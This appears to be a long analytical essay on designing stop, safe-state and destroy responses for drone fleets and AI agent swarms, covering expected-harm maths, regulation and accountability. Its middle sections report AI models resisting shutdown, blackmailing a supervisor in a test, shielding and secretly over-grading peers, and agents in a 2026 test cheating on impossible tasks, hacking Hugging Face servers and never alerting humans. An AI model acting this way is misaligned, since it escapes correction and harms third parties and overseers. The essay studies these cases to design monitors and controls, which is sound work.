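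Dud rates count only the devices that failed to fire, so they don't measure the risk of accidental firing. That risk matters for a fleet because almost none of its charges should ever fire, whereas a bomblet's device is meant to fire every time. The FAA's draft counts a flight safety system as reliable only if it also avoids ending normal flights. Suppose 1,000 drones each fly eight hours a day, and a charge goes off by accident once per million flight hours. The fleet would lose about three healthy drones a year to accidental explosions, possibly more than the number of hijacked drones it had to destroy.

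### The charge that didn't go off

A failed stop command leaves the machine as dangerous as it was before, but a failed destruct charge can make it more dangerous, because the machine may come down with live explosives on board. In April 2007, a buried M85 cluster submunition killed a woman in the Lebanese village of Aynata when she disturbed it while working in her garden.

An unarmed dud can be dangerous too. Tests that King and colleagues examined showed that rough handling or transport could arm an M85 and then set it off. The self-destruct device also makes clearance harder. Disposal teams can often make an older bomblet safe by pushing its slide back in, but a pin locks the M85's slide in place once it is armed. The device also gives the bomblet a second way to go off while somebody is working on it.

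Drone 7 could create the same problem in a park. If its charge failed to fire, the recovery worker wouldn't know whether the firing circuit was dead or only interrupted, and children might reach the drone first. The circuit could run on a capacitor that drains itself within minutes, leaving the charge without power to fire, like a mine with a flat battery. The town would still need a bomb disposal team to collect the drone. If the fleet relied instead on a short circuit after landing and that failed, the hijacker might get a working drone back, and the worker might have to handle a damaged battery.

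## Whether AI agents will police one another and accept being stopped

SkyGrid's inventors assumed that healthy drones would report a peer that broke the rules, and they gave each drone a separate override unit so that an accused drone couldn't resist. But an AI agent, which uses a large language model to plan work and carry it out through other software, may put finishing its task ahead of reporting a peer. It may also be able to interfere with the program that is supposed to stop it.

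### Stopping a program and its copies

All three responses have software versions, and each can leave something behind:

| Response | What it does to an agent | What it can leave behind |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | pauses the program and keeps its memory | half-finished work, sub-agents still running |
| Safe state | withdraws its permissions and restores an earlier state | messages sent, payments made, data copied elsewhere |
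| Destroy | deletes the program, its memory and its copies | any copy that nobody knew about |

Pausing an agent is less dangerous than cutting a drone's motors, which makes the drone fall, but it can still do harm if it comes between two steps that must both be completed. An agent paused halfway through a transfer may have taken money from one account without paying it into the other. Databases avoid this by treating the two steps as one transaction, which either completes or changes nothing, but an agent that works across several companies' systems often can't do the same.

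The safe-state response starts with the agent's permissions, such as the passwords and keys that let it read files or send email. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) suggests writing limits on agents as formal rules that a monitor can check while the agents run. One rule forbids an agent from using a permission after it has been withdrawn. Another allows an irreversible action only if it follows from an authorised plan. The second rule is necessary because restoring an earlier state works only on systems the operator controls. For example, restoring yesterday's files doesn't retrieve a customer list that an agent has emailed to a stranger.

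Deleting an agent is also less final than destroying a drone. Anyone with access can copy an agent in seconds, and thousands of other agents with the same tendencies may be running on the same model. An agent can start sub-agents to do parts of its work, and these may keep running after it is deleted.

### Models told to shut down

An operator can stop an agent from outside or tell it to stop. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials of the second method with thirteen models. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes the design. Each model worked through a list of maths problems, requesting them one at a time. Partway through, it was told that its next request would shut it down. The experimenters counted it as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

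The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. With an instruction in the user's prompt to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when told in the prompt that shutdown came first even if it interrupted the task, but only 2% of the time when told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

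Models were also less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. This is a problem for a fleet, because an operator would naturally put a rule about shutdown in the system prompt.

Critics doubt that the models were trying to survive. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning and concluded that the model was misguidedly trying to finish what it took to be its main task. The model stopped resisting when it was told clearly that shutdown had priority. Thorstad adds that three leading models also stopped resisting when the prompt told them how to shut themselves down, or told them that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. If the models were trying to survive, they should have resisted most when told they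 would be replaced.

Thorstad also objects that the experiment used one kind of task, that continuing to work did no significant harm, and that most of the resistance that survived clear instructions came from one model out of thirteen. The same caution applies to an earlier experiment, in which Anthropic's Claude 4 could infer from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. This shows that a model can behave this way in a contrived situation, but not how often it would in ordinary work.

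The critics are probably right about the motive, but that is little help to a fleet operator, because an agent that carries on after misunderstanding its instructions is still running. Even a resistance rate of 2% would leave 20 out of 1,000 agents running, and a hijacker could replace the clear instructions with others. The models in these trials could also reach the shutdown mechanism from inside their working environment. Red Hat rules out fencing devices that rely on a server to turn itself off, and the same rule makes sense for agents.

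### Models that protect other models

A self-policing fleet also needs agents that will vote against a peer. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They told each model about its past interactions with another model but never asked it to protect that model. All eight still disobeyed their instructions in order to prevent a peer's shutdown, in some settings up to 99% of the time. They did so more for peers that had been cooperative, but also for some they recognised as uncooperative. They also resisted their own shutdown more strongly when a peer was present.

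According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), in a test that closely resembles a vote, models that had to grade an underperforming peer inflated its scores to keep it above the shutdown threshold. In some cases they did this only when they thought nobody was watching. A fleet operator who tested the voting agents openly could therefore get a misleadingly good result.

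Duke University's *I'm sorry HAL, I can't say that* (2026) suggests that models may have absorbed human ideas about loyalty from their training text, or may have extended their training against causing harm to cover the deletion of another model. Neither explanation requires friendship between models. The setting may also have contributed, since a model given a description of a former partner could take it as a hint that the partner matters. Ambiguous instructions seem to explain less here than in the shutdown trials, because nobody had given the models the goal of protecting a peer.

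Shielding at a rate much lower than 99% would still damage a vote. In the earlier example, nine observers each flagged a faulty drone 90% of the time, and the fleet, which needed five votes to convict, did so 99.9% of the time. If each observer independently shielded the faulty drone half the time, each would vote to convict only 45% of the time, and the fleet would convict only 38% of faulty drones. If all nine ran the same model and shielded the drone on the same occasions, the fleet would convict about half.

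### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, evidence emerged outside a planned experiment, during an OpenAI cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents. Each agent was meant to break into a piece of software alone, through one specified flaw. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened from messages and about 1,300 transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

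Some of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. Stuck agents began looking for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave messages for one another. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 90% of these agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

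About 700 of these agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They gained control of some of its production servers on 11 July. Most hoped to learn how OpenAI scored the test. Within hours of starting the board, they had found a way to produce correct answers without doing the tasks. But they had read a paper about the test and believed the scoring would also check their methods. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

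The agents had many of the tools of a self-policing fleet. They assigned owners to shared work, told one another to hold off, and put risky proposals up for veto. When one agent responsible for a shared file stopped responding, a teammate looked up how long others had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown, and took over only when nobody objected. After some agents posted under other agents' names, at least 19 agents published cryptographic keys, and the board received 429 signed messages.

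These rules didn't always work. One agent waited about 40 seconds for a veto before going ahead, and another complained on the board that its peers were ignoring requests to pause. More importantly, the rules mostly served to keep the agents from getting in each other's way while they cheated.

Some agents even willingly took part in experiments likely to make them fail their tasks or crash, because the results might help the others. One went ahead after a peer asked whether it would accept "permadeath". This behavior is hard to reconcile with a general drive to survive and fits DeepMind's explanation better, although these agents were pursuing the group's goal as well as their own tasks.

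### A vote among the agents

Wijk and colleagues identified 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. More than 90% of them, or at least 480, joined it. A majority needed 267 votes, so the attackers could have convicted any agent that opposed them, while the remaining agents, at most 53, couldn't have convicted anyone even together.

A smaller jury would hardly have helped. If nine agents had been drawn at random from this group, and only those not taking part in the attack had voted to stop it, fewer than 1 in 1,000 draws would have produced five votes against it. Signatures would have authenticated the result without improving it.

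The agents on the board were not a fair sample of the tens of thousands in the test, because they had already gone looking for a way to cheat. Agents that never found the board might have voted differently, but they saw nothing of the attack and so had no evidence to vote on. Most of the agents with evidence shared a model, an impossible task and the same mistaken belief about the scoring, and common causes like these make a large vote little more informative than a single opinion.

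Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote in its reasoning that the task was impossible, but added, "peers doing it. We should continue." Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but carried on after a peer posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

A few agents did object. OpenAI quotes agents that called the activity unethical and declined to take part, and reports that some acted to stop a transfer of private data. Wijk and colleagues describe one that refused to join because it judged the activity malicious, and another that kept its stolen access but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. When an agent asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, another agent, which was probably taking part in the attack itself, vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent obeyed.

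None of the agents alerted a human, and a search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it. A design that starts an investigation after one report needs far fewer agents to act than one that requires a majority vote. If each of 1,200 agents had independently had a 1 in 400 chance of reporting, there would have been a 95% chance of at least one report.

That doesn't prove agents won't report their peers. Some said that reporting wasn't their task or that they had no user to tell, and nobody had given them an obvious way to report. A clear instruction and a working channel might have produced a different result. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test could fall more than 100-fold with the instructions and surrounding software used in its public products, but it was measuring misconduct, not willingness to report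 it.

### Shutting down a whole family

At about 1:30 a.m. on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that Wijk and colleagues identified as the attack's main coordinators. The researchers suspect that an outside process ended these agents' runs but don't know which. The attack slowed sharply without these agents, but others continued until Hugging Face shut them out the next day. Some then turned to OpenAI's own systems and had administrator access to a research cluster by 19 July, when a security alert led the company to begin stopping the test.

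Restoring an earlier state had already failed once. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents used an earlier message board in May and June. In early July, staff rebuilt the system that held the board, which erased the messages. Agents created a new board within days because the rebuild hadn't changed their model, which had been trained while the earlier board was available. OpenAI has since quarantined the model.

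When agents can start other agents, a stop order has to reach every descendant. If one agent starts three sub-agents, each of those starts three more, and the next generation does the same, there are 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 agents. Stopping only the first leaves 39 running. Blocking new launches first also matters. If a controller stops 30 agents a minute while each surviving agent starts a new one every minute, the number of agents keeps growing. If the controller blocks all launches first, it can stop all 40 in 80 seconds.

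A limited lifespan helps when the stop order can't reach every agent. Each agent receives permissions that expire after, for example, an hour unless somebody renews them, much like Sterritt's stay-alive signal. Sub-agents must inherit the limit. If every agent can start two others with a fresh hour each, one agent becomes 1,024 in ten hours, although none lasts longer than an hour. If a sub-agent's permissions instead expire no later than its parent's, the first agent and all its descendants lose access within the first hour. Barke and Murali include a similar rule that a sub-agent may hold only permissions its parent has. The services that accept the permissions should check the expiry date, since a copied agent on someone else's computer could ignore its own clock.

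Shorter runs would probably have reduced the trouble in July. OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the board, and many ran for several days. But the agent that started the board passed its notes about ten hours later to a successor with a much larger budget. The next agent can still use the notes, tools and stolen passwords that an expired agent leaves behind.

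A cap on the number of agents limits the scale of a failure. It has to apply to the whole family, because a limit of three sub-agents each still allowed 40 agents in the example above. If the July test had involved 30,000 agents, the 1,200 on the board would have been 4% of them. With a cap of 1,000 and the same share, there would have been 40. Forty attackers could still do harm, since 53 agents were enough to post more than 1,000 messages in the board's first three hours.

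Who can apply these limits depends on who runs the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), an August framework prepared for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings. Where one organisation governs every agent, it can act on the whole system. Where several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, none can act alone on all the agents. The open internet has no central authority. A company can therefore pass a stop order down to its own sub-agents, but if one of them has hired another company's agent, it can only ask that company to stop the agent, unless the two companies have agreed otherwise. The framework includes populations of replicating agents among the failures it examines, and on the open internet nobody can count or cap such a population.

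### Peers as witnesses, and a separate enforcer

The main argument for having agents monitor one another is that people can't watch thousands of them unaided. In July, hundreds of agents changed course within hours of a discovery, and single transcripts often ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits to have AI agents read the material. They think the inquiry would have been infeasible in that time without them.

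Peer agents may also understand what they see better than people do. The July agents wrote in dense abbreviations that other agents seemed to grasp immediately. The investigators at first mistook one agent's name for a project phase.

Their inquiry also shows the weakness of using AI agents to investigate their peers. The agents that read the transcripts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One did not make clear that an action was plainly malicious and deceptive. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that the agents reading the transcripts had lied, but were not confident that they would have noticed a lie.

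But speed and scale don't require a peer. A separate monitor can be just as fast, and it needn't share the agents' task, model or message board. *AgentDoG2* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, presents small models trained only to judge whether an agent's actions are safe. They did better than commercial models such as GPT-6.1-Sol on the laboratory's tests, and one version was almost 100 times as fast as its predecessor. OpenAI says its present monitors, which read agents' reasoning, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. The company made this estimate itself, after the event, but it is believable because the agents wrote so openly about what they were doing.

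OpenAI hadn't applied the monitors to this test, so they didn't prevent the attack. Earlier, on 27 June, a security tool had detected suspicious activity, and staff traced it to agents using a message board, but the on-call team advised that stopping the test wasn't necessary. An independent enforcer is of little use if it is switched off or if people don't act on its warnings.

The enforcer also has to be out of the agents' reach. Agents that could take over a research cluster could have taken over an enforcer running on it. OpenAI's report recommends several overlapping controls that don't depend on one another, and warns that models may attack the controls. A single enforcer would bring back SkyGrid's single-master problem, but two or three separate enforcers, each able to pause an agent, would be harder to disable.

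An enforcer can't catch what its rules leave out. In one of Barke and Murali's examples, an agent is allowed to read an email and send a reply, and a monitor checks those two events. If the agent leaks a password in between, the monitor reports no violation. Monitors can also disagree even when both work correctly. If an agent hands a file to a sub-agent, one log may record that the agent gave up the file before the sub-agent started, and another that it did so afterwards. Only one of these versions may break the rule.

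Peers could fill some of these gaps by reporting problems that no rule mentioned, such as a leaked password. The enforcer could pause the accused agent while it checked the report. One report should be enough to trigger a pause, since a pause disrupts so little work. If each of 1,000 agents made one false report per 1,000 hours, and each report paused an agent for ten minutes, an average of only one-sixth of an agent would be idle. A hostile agent could send false reports continuously, so the enforcer would have to stop accepting reports from agents that were repeatedly wrong. The July agents had no such reporting channel, and a fleet operator would need to test whether agents used it when their own peers and tasks were at stake.

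OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. That would have been fast enough in July if the alert had come a day before the breach. It would be far too slow to stop an agent from sending a confidential file, which takes less than a second. The enforcer could pause that agent immediately, and staff could then take the half-hour to decide whether to let it continue. OpenAI says it eventually wants shutdown in severe cases to be fully autonomous.

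## When an irreversible response is justified and who may order it

Staff can restart an agent that a monitor paused by mistake, but they cannot restart a drone after its charge has gone off, or an agent after someone has deleted the only copy. A fleet that can destroy its own machines needs a way to weigh the harm of destroying a healthy machine against the harm of leaving a dangerous one running, and somebody needs the authority to decide.

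### The response with the lowest expected harm

The simplest rule compares averages. Let *P* be the probability that the accused machine is faulty. For each response, let *F* be the harm that follows if the machine is faulty and *C* the harm if it is conforming. The expected harm is

*E* = *P* × *F* + (1 − *P*) × *C*,

and the fleet chooses the response with the lowest *E*. The table applies this to drone 7 over ordinary streets. The harms are invented, in arbitrary units, to show how the calculation works.

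| Response | Harm if faulty | Harm if healthy | Expected harm at *P* = 75% | Expected harm at *P* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 0 | 75 | 1.0 |
| Safe state | 20 | 0.1 | 15.0 | 0.3 |
| Stop | 5 | 3 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Destroy | 2 | 10 | 4.0 | 9.9 |

Destroying drone 7 drops pieces that endanger people below, which accounts for 2 units whether or not the drone is faulty. Destroying it when it is healthy adds another 8, because the company loses a working machine and its parcel, while a hijacked drone counts as lost already. A stopped drone falls in one piece, so the danger to people below is only 1 unit. Repairs add 2 if the drone is healthy, and the chance that the hijacker recovers it and flies it again adds 4 if it is faulty.

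Setting two expected harms equal gives the probability at which the better choice changes. For stopping and destroying,

5*P* + 3(1 − *P*) = 2*P* + 10(1 − *P*), so *P* = 0.7.

By the same method, the fleet should do nothing below about 0.1%, bring the drone to a safe state between about 0.1% and about 16%, stop it between 16% and 70%, and destroy it above 70%.

The nine observers' votes implied a *P* of 75% if their errors were independent, and about 1% if a common cause could mislead them all. So the rule favours destruction in the first case, by half a unit, and a safe state in the second, where destroying the drone would be about 33 times as harmful as landing it. Both results assume that the charge works. If it failed one time in ten, roughly as often as M85 bomblets did in Lebanon, and drone 7 flew on each time, destroying a faulty drone would have an expected harm of nearly 12, and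 destruction would never be the best choice.

The drone's location matters as much as the probability. In the earlier playground example, an intact drone injured 0.5 children on average, and a drone broken into ten pieces injured two. If each injury counts as 40 units, stopping drone 7 over the school adds 20 units and destroying it adds 80. A safe landing also becomes riskier because the drone has to cross the grounds first, say 30 units for a faulty drone and 0.5 for a healthy one.

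Over the river, a falling drone hits no one, but the company loses it whether it is stopped or destroyed. Both responses therefore carry a loss of 8 units if the drone is healthy. If it is faulty, the loss is zero for destruction and 1 for a stop, because the hijacker might retrieve a stopped drone from the water.

| Below drone 7 | Safe state is best | Stop is best | Destroy is best |
|---|---|---|---|
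| Ordinary streets | 0.1% to 16% | 16% to 70% | above 70% |
| School playground | 0.7% to 82% | above 82% | never |
| River | 0.1% to 28% | never | above 28% |

At 75%, then, the same nine votes would justify destroying drone 7 over the river and landing it if it is over the school.

### Whose harm, and what waiting is worth

Adding everyone's harm together doesn't show who suffers it. Suppose *P* is 50% over ordinary streets. Stopping the drone has an expected harm of 4 units and destroying it 6, so the rule favours a stop. But the public suffers 3 of the 4 units from a stop and 2 of the 6 from destruction. Under the rule, people in the street therefore bear extra risk so that the company saves part of the cost of a drone.

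This is harder to defend when the people at risk have not consented. A warehouse worker is trained and paid to work near robots, but a child in a playground has not agreed to the risk. One remedy is to first set a limit on risk to the public and then compare total harms only among the responses that meet it. The FAA does something similar for rockets when it forbids an abort that would expose the public to more risk than letting the flight continue. Over the school at 75%, doing nothing has an expected harm to the public of 75 units and destruction has 82, so a limit like the FAA's would exclude destruction before anyone considered the price of the drone.

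The rule also assumes that the fleet must choose immediately. Suppose a rooftop radar could check drone 7 for the fault with 95% accuracy, and the fleet would destroy the drone if the radar confirmed the fault and land it otherwise. Over ordinary streets, with an initial 75% probability of a fault, this check would lower the expected harm from 4.0 to 2.3 units. Waiting for the radar is therefore worthwhile if the delay adds less than 1.7 units of expected harm.

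How long the fleet can wait depends on how quickly the harm would occur. If a faulty drone does its 100 units of harm evenly over five minutes, each second of waiting adds about a quarter of a unit, and the fleet can wait nearly seven seconds. If all the harm will occur in the next ten seconds, the fleet can wait only about a fifth of a second.

Destroying a drone can also destroy evidence. In an intact drone, investigators may find the hijacker's code, or find that a bad update caused the fault and that the other 19 drones have it too. The shared ledger would survive, but it records only what other machines observed from outside. At 75%, destruction is better than stopping by only half a unit, so stopping would be the better choice if the evidence were worth more than that.

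### When nobody knows the probability

The 75% and the 1% came from identical votes. They differ only in the assumed rate at which something misleads all nine observers at once, and the fleet can't estimate that rate from the votes.

Suppose the operator thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that such errors are as common as the second calculation assumed. A million checks produce about 133 convictions if errors are independent and about 10,100 if they are not. Weighting these figures 9 to 1 gives roughly 1,130 convictions, about 100 of them correct. *P* is therefore about 9%, and the fleet should land the drone. Averaging 75% and 1% in the same proportions would give 68%, for which the best response over ordinary streets is a stop. That average is wrong because it ignores how much more frequent convictions are when errors share a common cause.

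A small suspicion that the observers share a weakness is thus enough to rule out destruction. This is probably the strongest objection to letting the observers destroy a machine by vote, since the operator of a new fleet will have little data on how often they make the same mistake.

An operator who can't put even a rough probability on that suspicion can instead compare how much worse each response could be than the best one. Over ordinary streets, stopping drone 7 is at most 2.7 units worse, whether *P* is 75% or 1%. Destroying it could be 9.6 units worse, and landing it 11. Over the school, landing is best at both probabilities, so the operator doesn't need to know which is right.

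### Starting with the mildest response

The CAA's guidance and SkyGrid's patent both use graded responses. A fleet could apply such responses in sequence, moving to a harsher one only if the milder one fails. The peers might order drone 7 to hover, then land it through its override unit, then cut its motors, and fire a charge only if all of these failed.

Escalation limits the harm from mistakes, since a healthy drone ordered to hover for ten seconds loses only that time. The first step also tests whether the drone has been hijacked. Suppose a healthy drone obeys an order to hover 99% of the time and a hijacked one 10% of the time. If *P*, the probability that the drone is hijacked, was 75% beforehand, it rises to 99.6% if the drone flies on and falls to 23% if it hovers. A clever hijacker might obey to look innocent, but the drone can do little harm while it hovers. Jamming makes the test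 unreliable, because a healthy drone that never received the order will also fly on.

The main argument against escalating step by step is that people may die during the delay. A drone 300 metres from a crowd, flying towards it at 15 metres per second, arrives in 20 seconds. If the fleet allows ten seconds for the order to hover and another ten for the override unit to take control, the drone will reach the crowd before the fleet can move to the third step and destroy it.

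If that drone is carrying explosives, the harms change too. Let *P* now be the chance that drone 7 is both hijacked and carrying a bomb. If it is, suppose doing nothing causes 10,000 units of harm, trying to land it 2,000, cutting its motors 200 and destroying it 20. If it is an ordinary delivery drone, the harms are as before. Destruction is then the best response whenever *P* is above about 4%.

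This is a good reason to let the fleet skip steps, but a hijacker could exploit the exception by convincing the peers that a drone might be carrying a bomb, which lowers the certainty they need from 70% to 4%. The claim about the cargo therefore needs evidence that doesn't come from the drones making the accusation, such as a failed check on the loading record that the depot signed, or a reading from a sensor on the ground.

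### Putting a person in the decision

Requiring a person to approve every destruction adds a safeguard but delays the response. An operator who decided as fast as a launch safety officer would take three to five seconds, during which drone 7 would fly 45 to 75 metres. An operator who first had to find the right camera might need 30 seconds, during which it would fly 450 metres. Such a delay may be acceptable over fields, but not when a bomb is approaching a crowd.

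The number of convictions the operator must review also matters. If the observers check each of the 20 drones every ten seconds for eight hours, they make 57,600 checks a day. At the fault rate assumed earlier, with independent errors, the operator would receive about eight convictions a day, of which about six would be correct. With the common cause, the operator would receive about 580, and still only about six would be correct. A person who sees nearly 100 false convictions for every correct one will soon start approving or rejecting them out of habit.

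The operator also needs evidence the peers do not have, such as live video from a fixed camera. A map drawn from the same false satellite positions would contain the same error.

A veto is quicker to arrange than an approval, but it treats silence as consent. If the fleet announces that it will destroy drone 7 in ten seconds unless a person objects, it will also destroy the drone when the operator doesn't answer because the radio is jammed or 580 cases are waiting.

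Conditions set in advance, as in rocketry, would work better. A named person could sign a permission for the override unit to fire its charge at a drone whose cargo has failed inspection, but only over the river and between two and four in the afternoon. The charge could not fire without this permission, which would expire like one of RoboRebound's tokens. The fleet could then act in milliseconds on a judgement that a person had hours to consider. In a situation nobody had foreseen, the fleet would have no permission to destroy a drone and would have to stop or land it instead.

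### The European stop button

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can, where appropriate, bring them to a halt in a safe state with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure".

This duty does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but that July the European Union postponed it to 2 December 2027 for AI in sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. One reason was that technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament keeps up to date, reports that by October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one of the standards they were preparing for the Act, on quality management.

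Even after those dates, Article 14 won't apply directly to drone 7, because civil aviation has its own legislation. The European Commission must take the AI Act's requirements into account when it makes new aviation rules. Warehouse robots will also come under separate rules, because the July amendment moved machinery out of the Act's main regime. Under the same amendment, the Commission must write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. A memorandum published by the Northern Ireland Assembly lists the potential for human oversight among those requirements.

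Article 14 gives people the power to stop a machine but doesn't forbid other machines from stopping it first, so a fleet whose members could halt one another would probably comply as long as its human overseers could halt them too. The article has no provision on destruction. It also combines stopping with reaching a safe state, and the two can conflict, because a drone that halts as soon as someone presses the button may not be in a safe state.

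### American rules for autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, is more directly relevant to irreversible force. It covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. The department issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The directive excludes unarmed vehicles and autonomous cyber capabilities, so it wouldn't govern a parcel drone or a group of software agents.

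Under the 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, an autonomous weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get further input from an operator before continuing. Operators must have clear procedures for switching its functions off, and the department must be able to deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour.

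The 2023 version has no separate rule for a weapon that loses contact. It counts degraded communications and jamming among the causes of failure, and requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. It defines this as reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level, not removing the risk "by never engaging targets". The department accepts some wrongful harm in order to act at all, as the expected-harm rule does.

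The 2012 version was more specific. If a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle lost contact, it was not allowed to choose and attack targets that no authorised person had already selected. A civilian fleet could adopt the same principle. A drone that lost contact with its operators would still be allowed to make a misbehaving peer land, but not to destroy it.

The directive requires three senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces field them. It exempts weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles against rapid or overwhelming attacks, provided that an operator supervises the weapon and the targets are objects rather than people. It also exempts the supervised defence of uncrewed vehicles, which might cover a military fleet that shot down its own captured drone. Under the directive, supervision means that the operator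 can stop the weapon before it does unacceptable damage, which is hard if its attack lasts half a second.

The effectiveness of these rules is hard to judge. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that the department had disclosed little about how it applied the directive to particular weapons. The rules may also change every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the department 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that.

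### Who may hold the off switch

The same memorandum restricts who can stop a military AI system. It directs agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or materially modify a system that US forces depend on without the federal government's knowledge and approval. According to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (2026), a company could not withdraw a deployed model on its own, even if it had safety concerns about the model's military use.

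The provision followed a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Pentagon took coercive action against the company early in 2026, after Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance.

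The restriction has a reasonable security argument behind it. A supplier's off switch is one more device that an enemy could seize, and a supplier that used it mid-mission could get soldiers killed. But the supplier may be the first to notice a defect that affects every copy of a model, and waiting for approval would leave all of them running. The memorandum allows a government-approved shutdown, so the practical question is how quickly an official can answer. An agency could agree in advance on the kinds of defect that justify an immediate pause, just as launch operators agree on flight limits.

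When a civilian fleet has drones from several makers, letting each maker ground its own drones makes a defect easier to contain, but it also creates more ways to ground a healthy fleet by mistake. Letting makers land their drones but not destroy them would keep most of the benefit for containing defects.

### Who answers for a wrongful vote

Suppose a false satellite signal misleads the observers, they vote to destroy drone 7, and a falling piece injures a cyclist. The ledger records which drones voted, but that doesn't settle which person is responsible. If all nine voted to convict and five votes were enough, the owner of any one drone can truthfully argue that the result would have been the same without its vote. If exactly five voted to convict, each vote was decisive. It would be odd for an owner's responsibility to depend on how many other drones the signal gave false readings to.

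Earlier human decisions are a better place to look for responsibility. People set the threshold at five, let all nine observers rely on the same satellite signal, and fitted an explosive charge to a drone that flies over streets. The Department of Defense likewise holds its personnel responsible for how they develop, deploy and use AI, and requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates an autonomous weapon to do so with appropriate care and within the law of war. The White House memorandum also keeps commanders and agency heads accountable for protecting civil liberties when their organisations use AI.

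Critics of such clauses object that it is unfair to hold a person responsible for a choice that machines made in milliseconds. The strength of this objection depends on what the person controlled. Someone can fairly be held responsible if they signed the conditions for destruction, had time to study them and could have refused. It is unfair to hold a supervisor responsible who had ten seconds to veto each of 580 cases, and naming that supervisor in a procedure mainly protects the people who designed the procedure.

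Compensating people is easier than assigning blame. Every owner in the fleet could pay into a fund that compensates an injured bystander or the owner of a wrongly destroyed drone, without anyone having to prove negligence. False accusations would then cost the owners money, giving them a reason to improve the observers or remove the explosive charges. Money can't make up for a death as it can for a lost drone, so a separate limit on risk to the public would still be necessary.

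### Whether the machine can be harmed

The calculations so far have counted only harm to people and property. On the usual view, a machine has no interests, and destroying it wrongs nobody except its owner. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson defended a strong version of this view in *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), arguing that people design and own robots, remain responsible for them, and should not build robots to which they would owe moral obligations.

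Others think some AI systems might come to have interests. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued that there is a realistic possibility that some will be conscious or "robustly agentic" in the near future. A conscious system could have experiences that go well or badly for it, and a robustly agentic one could pursue its own goals in sophisticated ways. They argued that companies should start assessing the question, but did not claim that any existing system has these properties.

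The expected-harm rule could include the possibility that a machine has interests as one more term. Destroying drone 7 at 75% was better than stopping it by half a unit. If there were a 1% chance that the drone had interests, and destruction would harm them by more than 50 units, stopping it would be better. But nobody knows how to estimate either number, and a large enough guess would rule out destroying any machine, however dangerous. For the flight controller of a delivery drone, there is little reason to put the probability noticeably above zero. The possibility is more serious for large language models, but even there it is a reason to preserve a system rather than to leave it running.

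Anthropic adopted a policy of this kind in November 2025. In *Commitments on Model Deprecation and Preservation*, it promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it responds. When Anthropic retires a model, it will interview the model about its development and use and record any preferences the model expresses about future models. It did not promise to act on those preferences.

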